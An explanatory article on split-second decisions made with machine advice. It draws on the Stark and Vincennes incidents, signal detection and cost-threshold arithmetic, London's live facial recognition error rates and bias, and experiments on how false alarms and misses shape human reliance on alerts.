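# Explanation and override for people who decide within seconds with AI assistance

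## Deciding in seconds with a machine's advice

A split-second decision is one that a person must make within seconds, without time to check the evidence fully. Naval officers, police officers, pilots, drivers, emergency doctors and school guards all make such decisions, increasingly with a decision aid, a system that informs or advises the person who makes the final decision. The aid may label an aircraft, match a face, flag an object in a bag or sound an alarm. The person has a few seconds to judge both the situation and the advice.

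Research on this problem predates current AI. Much of the military work began after two incidents in the Persian Gulf, less than fourteen months apart. In one, the crew of an American warship underestimated the threat from an approaching aircraft, and in the other, a different crew overestimated it.

### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling international waters. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, but its aircraft regularly attacked shipping in the Gulf.

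The Navy's formal investigation (copy released by the US Navy, 2018) reconstructs the last minutes. The watch in the ship's combat information centre tracked the fighter on radar and assumed it would fly past. At about 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge of the watch told him to wait. At about 21:05 the fighter turned toward the ship, but nobody in the room noticed at the time. The first missile left the aircraft at about 21:07 and struck two minutes later, and Stark never fired a weapon.

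Some later accounts depart from this record. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the toll as 27 and says that the commander decided not to engage. In fact the captain was in his cabin, and nobody had told him that his ship had the fighter on radar. The failure was closer to an assumption that nobody revisited than to a decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its combat system properly.

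After the attack on USS Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Those rules were in force on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), from the United Nations' aviation agency, gives this death toll and attributes the loss to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft".

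The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and weapons-control system that recorded its measurements on tape second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the investigating officer, could therefore compare the recordings with what the sailors reported at the time and remembered afterwards. The table is based on his findings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

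| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Transponder code 6760, in a mode that civil aircraft use | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet; still only code 6760 | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Inbound F-14; one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight |
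| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Some operators recalled a descent |
| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 feet, 382 knots | Descending, gaining speed |
| 06:54 | 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

Two errors account for most of the gap. The first began with a real signal. A sailor responsible for identification had selected the Airbus on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read transponder codes did not follow the aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area around the airfield, which military and civil aircraft shared. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The sailor announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the large displays in front of the captain.

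The second error is harder to explain. A petty officer called out falling altitudes over the internal circuit while his own console showed a climb. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought it possible that the petty officer had read out distances that others took for altitudes, or had confused the two himself. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own console, which would have shown the climb. The large displays could not show altitude in real time. One sailor's figure of 7,800 feet was the height of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile struck.

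The ship detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire, but Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat only about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided. For most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the hard turns needed to aim the other were throwing books and equipment off the desks. He had planned to engage at 20 miles but held his fire when the aircraft reached that distance. He made his decision 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

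His superiors disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing, had not answered any warning and could have attacked from its true altitude. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had taken his tactical information only from the ship's computers. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, based on how close it would pass to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of detected radar emissions and precedent. The comparison is only partial, because the aircraft was flying toward Rogers's ship and not toward the Sides.

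The Vincennes crew therefore disregarded correct machine output as well as acting in haste. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classes this as algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice in favour of one's own judgment. But the paper goes too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It measured a steady climb and received a code that military aircraft can also send, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Most of the crew also listened to each other instead of looking at the altitude reading, so they never weighed it and rejected it. In his first public statement, Crowe repeated the crew's account that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

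### What makes a decision split-second

In this situation, a person has only seconds to decide, the evidence is incomplete, the action is hard to undo, and a decision aid has already produced a recommendation.

The time budget is the interval between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an action still helps. For an approaching object it is simple arithmetic:

time budget = (distance at first usable warning − distance at last useful action) ÷ closing speed

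The Airbus covered a little over six nautical miles a minute near the end, so it took about a minute and a half to go from 20 miles away to 10. A longer-range radar gives more time only if the aircraft starts far enough away, and Vincennes was fighting 47 miles from an airfield. The time available also depends on who is deciding, because a captain busy with another battle can't use a warning that has only reached a subordinate's console.

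Evidence can also be incomplete because the available data are ambiguous. Hutchins and colleagues count about twelve variables that bear on whether an aircraft is a threat, and most can have the same values for friendly and hostile aircraft. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspect. Between those heights, altitude alone does little to show whether an aircraft is a threat, and Flight 655 spent its last two minutes in that range. Whether it was climbing or descending was more informative than its altitude, and the crew got that wrong.

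A fired missile cannot be called back, but waiting can be just as final, as it was on the USS Stark. Doing nothing is therefore not a safe default in a split-second decision, because the person cannot postpone the choice until more is known, as people ordinarily can when they are uncertain.

The fourth condition makes this a problem about advice. A sailor typed the label "F-14" on the Vincennes, and in newer systems software may produce such a label. In both cases, the person who must act sees the conclusion before the evidence for it.

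Slower advice falls outside the definition because the person has time to check it. A radiologist whose software marks a spot on a scan can enlarge the image, compare it with last year's or ask a colleague. Many military systems are closer to this case. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command reportedly used in the war against Iran to bring commanders targeting information in minutes instead of the usual hours or days. Commanders can do some checking in those minutes if they use the time that way. Full automation also falls outside the definition. An airbag fires without any decision by the driver, and an explanation of why it fired helps only investigators.

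### How experts decide at this speed

In textbook decision theory, a person lists the options, scores each against weighted criteria and picks the highest total, which takes time. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied how experienced people decide without that time. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' service, about a difficult incident each had commanded, and examined 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, he had recognised the situation as a familiar type, and the usual response had come to mind with that recognition.

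Klein and colleagues called this pattern the recognition-primed decision. The expert matches the scene to a remembered type, takes the action that goes with that type and, if time allows, checks whether it would work here. The officers seldom saw themselves as choosing, and the interviewers had to press them to name alternatives.

The officers described their own thinking after the fact, often months later, and such accounts can be tidier than the thinking was. But the interviewers looked first for deliberate comparison and turned to other descriptions only when they could not find it, which should have made the result they got less likely. The finding also does not show that recognition gives the right answer. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, noted that the same model can help explain bad decisions. Vincennes fits that explanation well, because an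 aircraft from a military airfield, closing and silent in the middle of a battle, matched a type that the crew had been warned about.

A list of reasons for each option can help someone who is comparing options, but someone who has already recognised a situation as an attack is no longer comparing, and reads whatever arrives next in the light of the attack. Spending ten seconds on a paragraph would also have used up a third or more of the interval between the first false report of a descent and the decision to fire. An explanation has the best chance of helping if it prompts the person to reconsider what they recognised, by placing the one conflicting fact where they are already looking. Crowe came close to this when he proposed that the large displays show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison,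 Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype that was also built around how officers recognise situations.

### The basic terms and questions

The crew of the Vincennes treated a harmless aircraft as a threat (a false positive, or false alarm), while the crew of the Stark treated a real threat as harmless (a false negative, or miss). Which error becomes more common depends partly on the threshold, the strength of evidence at which a system alerts or a person acts. The rules issued after the Stark incident in effect lowered that threshold. With the same sensors and crews, lowering the threshold means catching more attackers but also endangering more airliners.

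How many more depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything examined. People at the scene can easily misjudge it. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft or vessels 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights, though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week. An officer who judged by his own radio calls would have thought airliners were rare. He might also have forgotten that military aircraft usually do not attack; the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on a ship was in February.

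A decision aid can give a recommendation, which identifies an object or an action to take, such as "F-14" or "climb". Or it can give an evidence display, which shows the situation and leaves the conclusion to the person, as the altitude readout on Vincennes did. Recommendations encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two errors that result: failing to act because the machine raised no alert, and acting on a wrong alert. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. The usual safeguard is an override, in which a person stops, reverses or replaces what the system does or advises. An override helps only if the person can tell in time that the system is mistaken, and the person may be the one who is mistaken, as on Vincennes.

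Anyone who deploys such an aid has to decide what it should show in the seconds available, where to set the threshold when one error can sink a ship and the other can bring down an airliner, and who is accountable for the outcome. After Vincennes, Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Crowe recommended against the letter, the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn, and no one in the Navy faced discipline.

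## The unequal costs of false positives and false negatives

The revised rules of engagement in the Gulf lowered the risk of another successful attack like the one on the Stark, but raised the risk of shooting down a civilian aircraft, as the Vincennes did. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off between false negatives and false positives. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s to analyse radar, and psychologists then applied it to human observers. Together with a rule from decision theory, it shows how strong the evidence must be before it makes sense to act.

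### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a detector gives each scene a single score, which is higher the more the scene resembles a threat. Harmless scenes mostly score low and threats mostly score high, but the two groups overlap. An umbrella in bad light can outscore a half-hidden rifle. The system alerts whenever a score is above a set threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that score above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of threats that score below it.

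For a given detector, moving the decision threshold reduces either false positives or false negatives only by increasing the other. Only a better detector can reduce both, because it further separates the distributions of signal and noise. Signal detection theory measures this separation in standard deviations and calls it d′ ("d-prime").

People also have a threshold for how much evidence they need before they act. A crew that shoots at airliners may be bad at telling them from fighters, or it may be good at that but willing to fire on weak evidence. Better displays and training help with the first problem, and different orders help with the second.

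### The rule for acting

The right threshold for acting depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given everything the person knows. C_FP, the cost of a false positive, is how much worse it is to act against something harmless than to leave it alone. C_FN, the cost of a false negative, is how much worse it is to ignore a real threat than to act against it. C_FN therefore includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, so it is zero if the missile will hit no matter what the crew does.

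Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability at which a person should act depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the person should act when the problem is at least 50% likely to be real. If a miss is far worse, a small probability is enough.

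The two ships give an example if we count only deaths. If a wrongly fired missile kills 290 people and a missed attack kills 37, the captain should be 290 ÷ 327, or 89%, sure before he fires. If the missed attack would kill 290 sailors, he needs to be only 50% sure. The real calculation is harder because a captain doesn't know how many people are aboard an aircraft he can't identify, so his C_FP has to be an average over everything the aircraft might be if it is harmless.

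The same rule has a second form, which separates what the detector contributes from what it can't supply. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the threat is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the scene is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat after the evidence equal the odds before it times this ratio. With b for the base rate, a person should act when

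likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FP ÷ C_FN) × (1 − b) ÷ b

The left side depends on the detector, while the right side depends on the consequences of the action and how rare threats are at that place, neither of which is a property of the software.

### A camera that flags guns

Suppose software watches a school's cameras for guns, and one scene in 10,000 contains a gun. The software detects 99% of guns and flags 0.1% of harmless scenes. In a million scenes, it flags 99 of the 100 that contain a gun and about 1,000 of the 999,900 that don't. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 9% (99 of roughly 1,100).

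Harmless scenes outnumber guns so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the alerts. The share of alerts that come from guns is therefore far below the figure near 99% that many people expect, which is the share of guns that set off an alert.

Whether 9% is high enough to act on depends on how the school responds. Suppose that when the response is mild, such as sending a guard to look, a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Sending the guard then makes sense from 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so 9% is enough. An armed response to a false alert does much more harm. At Kenwood High School near Baltimore, for instance, police handcuffed a student in 2025 after software flagged his bag of crisps as a gun. If a miss does only 5 times as much harm as a false alarm when the response is armed, that response makes sense only from 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, and the same alert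 doesn't justify it.

Each action therefore needs its own threshold, rather than one threshold for the detector. This supports graded responses, in which a weak alert triggers a minor, reversible step and a drastic step waits for more evidence. The minor step often supplies that evidence, since a guard who goes to look may see a gun or a bag of crisps. But this takes time. If a gunman could start shooting before the guard arrives, somebody has to decide on the armed response while the probability of a gun is still 9%. If missing a gunman does five times as much harm as a needless armed response, they should hold back, even though one alert in eleven is real. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably thinks the true ratio is higher than 5.

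The school could also move the alert threshold. The table shows the effect of doing so, assuming both humps are bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, this camera has a d′ of about 5.4.

| Guns detected | Harmless scenes flagged | False alerts per million scenes | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95.5% | 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
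| 87.5% | 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Real scores seldom follow a bell curve this far into the tails, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But they show that when threats are rare, giving up a few detections can remove most of the false alerts.

The 9% chance of a gun is an average over strong and weak alerts. Under the bell-curve assumption, a scene that only just reaches the threshold in the second row has about one chance in 1,300 of containing a gun, far below the 5% that justifies even sending a guard. A person who receives a bare alert can't tell such a scene from a near-certain one and has to treat both as having a 9% chance. With the ratio at 20, the best single threshold would lie between the last two rows of the table and would detect about 94% of guns with fewer than 60 false alerts per million scenes.

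### A person who checks the alerts

In most such systems, a person looks at an alert before anyone responds. Suppose this person passes on 90% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones. Then 89 of the 99 real alerts get through, along with 200 of the 1,000 false ones. About 31% of the passed alerts are now real, which is enough for an armed response. But the school now misses 11% of guns, up from 1% with the software alone.

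If the checker instead mostly copies the machine and passes 80% of the false alerts, the share of passed alerts that are real drops to about 10%, barely higher than with no check, and the school still misses 11% of guns. A pass from the careful checker multiplies the odds that an alert is real by a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), while a pass from the copying checker multiplies them by about 1.1.

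The next table adds up the costs per million scenes, counting each false response as one unit.

| Policy | False responses | Guns missed | Cost if a miss counts 20 | Cost if a miss counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Respond to every alert | 1,000 | 1 | 1,020 | 1,005 |
| Respond after a careful check | 200 | 11 | 418 | 254 |
| Respond after a copying check | 800 | 11 | 1,018 | 854 |

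A careful check is the best policy in both columns. A copying check gains nothing when a miss counts 20, because the guns it misses offset the false alarms it stops. When a miss counts 5, sending armed officers after a copying check is worse than never sending them. The value of requiring a human to confirm each alert therefore depends on how many false alerts that human rejects, which an organisation can measure by mixing known false alerts into the stream. The table leaves out the time a check takes, which can increase the harm from a real gun by delaying the response.

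### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has published enough about its live facial recognition to put real numbers into this scheme. Cameras, most of them on vans, film everyone who walks past. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score reaches the threshold, officers receive an alert, compare the two pictures and quickly decide whether to stop the person. Under the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the national police guidance, alerts should arrive fast enough for officers to respond before the person has moved too far away.

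The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) for 6 January to 16 October total about 295 deployments, 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts, all at a threshold of 0.64. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false. They classed about 50 others as true without confirming them, but even if all of these were wrong, about 98% of alerts would have identified the right person.

In the gun camera example, 9% of alerts were correct. Part of the difference comes from the base rate. About one face in 1,600 produced a true alert, so wanted people were at least six times as common in these crowds as guns are in the example. The rest comes from the false alert rate, which was about one per 270,000 faces, compared with one per 1,000 harmless scenes for the gun camera.

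Two other trials show the effect of the base rate almost in isolation. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police ran fixed cameras for six months from October 2025. They scanned 470,000 faces and gave one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The police force for London's railways scanned a little over 500,000 faces and also had one false match, but no arrests came directly from the technology, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The two systems gave about the same number of false alerts per face. The difference in arrests is most likely because few people on the watchlist walked past the railway cameras, although a system that failed to recognise them would have given the same result.

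A false alert rate per face can mislead because it doesn't show what share of alerts are wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces. The rate would be the same if the system had produced only ten alerts and all of them had been wrong. The College of Policing advises forces to keep false alerts to 0.1% of faces or fewer in most situations. If the London cameras had run at that limit in 2026, they would have produced about 4,650 false alerts alongside 2,860 true ones, and only 38% of alerts would have been correct.

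London's Metropolitan Police has also raised its threshold. According to Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the force's policy, the threshold was 0.6 from January 2020 and 0.62 for two weeks in July 2024, and has been 0.64 since 25 July 2024. From January to early September 2024, mostly at 0.6, the system gave one false alert per 33,435 faces. The 2026 rate is about an eighth of that, but the sites and watchlists also changed, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Longer watchlists raise the rate because each added face is another chance of a lookalike. In laboratory tests at 0.6, a list of 1,000 people gave a false match for one passer-by in 60,000, and a list of 10,000 gave one in 6,000. The 2026 lists hold about 15,000 to 19,000 people.

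It is harder to find out how many more suspects were missed because of the higher threshold. The deployment record doesn't count wanted people who walked past without an alert, and nobody knows how many there were. The College of Policing describes the only practical test, which is to put police staff on a special watchlist, send them past the cameras and count how often the system recognises them. It also warns forces and suppliers against focusing too much on that recognition rate, since raising it may produce more false alerts than officers can manage.

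Even a correct alert shows only who someone is. On 30 and 31 August 2026, cameras around the Notting Hill Carnival produced 221 alerts, one of them false. Officers made 129 arrests and took no action on 76 alerts. Some people are on the watchlist because a court has put conditions on them, and they may be complying with those conditions.

The police response is graded, at least on paper. Under the force's policy, as Holgate and Farbey quote it, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, but officers will generally be expected to speak to the person. In the year to September 2025 the system gave ten false alerts. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers let four of the people walk on, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. Officers therefore passed six of the ten false alerts at the first check, which is closer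 to the copying checker than to the careful one. But the conversation is a second check, and officers caught all the remaining errors there.

In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He says they held him for 30 minutes, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Even when people doubt a match, their check can still seriously harm an innocent person if they have no guidance on when to stop. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that Britain's data protection regulator also found that the force does not refresh its training on the live system or officially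 record who has completed it.

The threshold affects who suffers the errors as well as how many there are. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the London system on volunteers and police footage. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, it found no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and a significant imbalance affecting Black people appeared.

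Results on the street are less reassuring. Eight of the ten people in that year's false alerts were Black. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant, citing the tiny sample, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. By a simple binomial calculation, eight out of ten would be unsurprising only if about 45% or more of the people scanned were Black, compared with 13.5% of Londoners in the 2021 census. The share near the cameras may well exceed the city's average, because the force sends them to high-crime areas. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a false match requires someone on the list who looks similar. Ten cases are too few to establish or rule out a fault in the software.

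### Objections, and who sets the ratio

The rule requires a base rate, which is often unknown, but the person who sets the policy only has to know which side of a break-even point it lies on. For the gun camera, sending a guard makes sense if at least one scene in about 20,000 contains a gun, and an armed response makes sense if at least one in about 5,000 does. Where alerts are frequent, a log of their outcomes shows what share were correct, as it does in London. Schools can't rely on this. If one scene in ten million contains a gun, which may be closer to the truth for most schools, the same camera would be right about once in 10,000 alerts, and no plausible cost ratio would justify an armed response to an unchecked alert.

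Some people reject the weighing itself. They hold that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, so deaths on the two sides do not cancel out. A higher C_FP can express a moderate version of this view. Someone who thinks killing a bystander is ten times as bad as failing to prevent a death would have to be 91% sure before shooting to save one life, but only 33% sure to save twenty. People with a stricter view would object to the lower threshold, because they don't think saving more lives makes it more acceptable to shoot someone who may be harmless. No finite ratio captures that position. It works better as a separate limit on the calculation, such as a standard of proof that a shooter has to meet whatever the stakes. The law of armed conflict has a similar rule, which presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. But evidence is never complete, so a standard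 of certainty would forbid every shot, including the one that could have protected the Stark.

Another objection is that the formula adds up costs as though the same people bore them all. A sensitive gun camera benefits all the pupils of a school, but its false alarm harmed the pupil with the crisps. Policymakers often make such trades, and they can give extra weight to harm that falls on people who gain nothing, or compensate them afterwards. The Metropolitan Police agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. Money can make up for being stopped on a pavement for half an hour, but it can't help someone whom officers have shot.

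The complaint is stronger when the errors fall mainly on one group. British police also search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for matches to a picture of a suspect. There is time to check these matches, but the arithmetic is the same. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that, in tests at one setting, the search gave false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. If the software finds true matches equally well in each group, a match for a white person is nearly 140 times stronger as evidence than a match for a Black person, and officers who treat the two alike are unknowingly accepting much weaker evidence against Black people.

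The history of that system shows how people weigh false positives against false negatives in practice. In September 2024 police chiefs learned of the bias and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and a month later the chiefs reversed the change, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Neither the chiefs' council nor the Home Office, the interior ministry, would tell them which threshold was in use. Both thresholds had real drawbacks, but the people in the false matches could not complain as the forces did, because they did not know that anyone was making the decision.

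Buyers of commercial detectors can be in the same position as those people if the supplier sets the threshold and they see only the alerts. The supplier has a reason to choose the threshold, since it knows best how its scores are distributed. But it does not know the buyer's base rate or what the buyer will do after an alert, and the rule needs both. It may also worry more about a missed gun, which would make the news, than about false alarms, which its customers have to deal with. A buyer could set the threshold sensibly if the supplier published both error rates at several settings. Independent laboratories already produce figures like these. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a National Physical Laboratory test of another live system, with a range of thresholds and watchlists of up to 180,000 people.

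In England and Wales, the College of Policing lets a senior officer in each force decide how many false alerts from live facial recognition are acceptable. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged London's policy in court, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. They lost in April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, held that the policy was clear enough to be lawful and stressed that political and social choices about policing are not for judges to make. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate (High Court, *Press Summary*, 2026), so the court did not have to weigh false stops against arrests. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

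In November 2026 the UK government announced plans for a law on police facial recognition and a regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police would also have to show, through independent tests, that their systems do not discriminate by age, gender or race.

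## How false alarms and misses change what people do

People adapt to a system's errors, unlike the person in the gun camera example, who passed on a fixed share of alerts whatever the camera did. A guard who has answered forty alerts and found an umbrella each time will be slower to get up for the next one. A guard whose camera once missed a gun will go back to watching the screens. Moving the threshold therefore changes how people behave as well as how often the camera errs.

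### Compliance and reliance on silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert. Reliance on silence is taking no action because the system has raised no alert, which leaves the person free to attend to other things. Meyer first drew this distinction from an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people used a warning system poorly whether or not its warnings were valid. He developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

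According to Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. These values can be very different for the same device. About 9% of the gun camera's alerts were correct, but its silence was wrong only about once in 999,000 scenes. A guard therefore has good reason to doubt any single alert, but almost no reason to watch the screens while the camera is quiet. Lowering the threshold makes alerts less believable and silence more believable. In theory, then, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance on silence.

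### What the experiments found

Dixon and Wickens (2006) had pilots fly a simulated drone and search for targets while an alarm monitored the aircraft's systems. As the theory predicts, more misses affected only how much pilots relied on the alarm's silence. More false alarms seemed to affect both that reliance and how pilots responded when the alarm sounded, but the measurements were too coarse to settle the matter.

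*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of this work with eye tracking and 39 student pilots. One group had a perfect alarm and another had no alarm. A third group's alarm missed one of ten failures and gave three false alarms, while a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

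When an alert came while pilots were inspecting a target, those with the perfect alarm took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges, those with the miss-prone alarm took 4, and those with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 16. The last group then spent several more seconds checking before they responded. Although the two imperfect alarms made only a few errors, pilots who used them under this workload detected fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. The false-alarm-prone group detected 42%, the miss-prone group 58%, and the group with no alarm 92%.

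The eye tracking also showed that while the alarm was silent, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots without an alarm. The false-alarm-prone alarm missed only one failure, but pilots with it still spent 11% of that time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as those with the perfect alarm.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley then built a more sensitive test, which they reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and in a 2007 journal article. They divided 32 students into groups that differed only in the alarm. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the system failed in half of them.

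| Alarm | Correct alerts | False alarms | Failures missed by the alarm | Students' d′ | Seconds to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. False alarms slowed this response and made students worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm.

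False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. The alarm that gave false alerts never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alert, they kept the ball centred less well than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses because they affect both how people respond to alerts and how much they rely on silence.

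The students may have started early as sensible preparation. Their alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was right in 40, so nearly every trial would require reading a difficult gauge. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because these students were also the slowest to respond. The groups were small, with about eight students in each, and the difference in joystick performance between the two faulty-alarm groups was not statistically significant.

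Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoided this difficulty by using alarms that all made both kinds of error and by showing a light on every trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each visible for two seconds, after a red light (threat) or a green one (no threat). In two of the groups the green light was right 90% of the time, while the red light was right 75% of the time in one and 95% in the other. Students relied on the green light when the red one was right 95% of the time, but ignored it completely when the red one was right 75% of the time. In the other two groups, changing the accuracy of the green light had no effect on compliance with the red.

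These students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so both errors were equally visible, and the asymmetry does not seem to arise because people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than a false alarm, and start checking for themselves as soon as anything shakes their trust. In a fuller report of this research, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found the same asymmetry in response times but not in how confident people felt. An organisation that only asks its staff whether they trust a quiet alarm could therefore fail to notice that they have stopped relying on it.

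Misses can be worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots with a display that warned of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better on a simultaneous flying task, and the experimenters concluded that a miss-prone system would have done more harm. The harm from false alarms probably depends on how long it takes to check an alert and whether the person must drop something important to do so.

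### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of compliance after repeated false alarms, when people respond late or stop responding. This can be rational, because an alert that is very unlikely to be real may not justify acting, or even checking it if the person is busy with something important. A pilot inspecting a target loses little by finishing the inspection before responding if the alert is probably false, but a lot if it is probably real.

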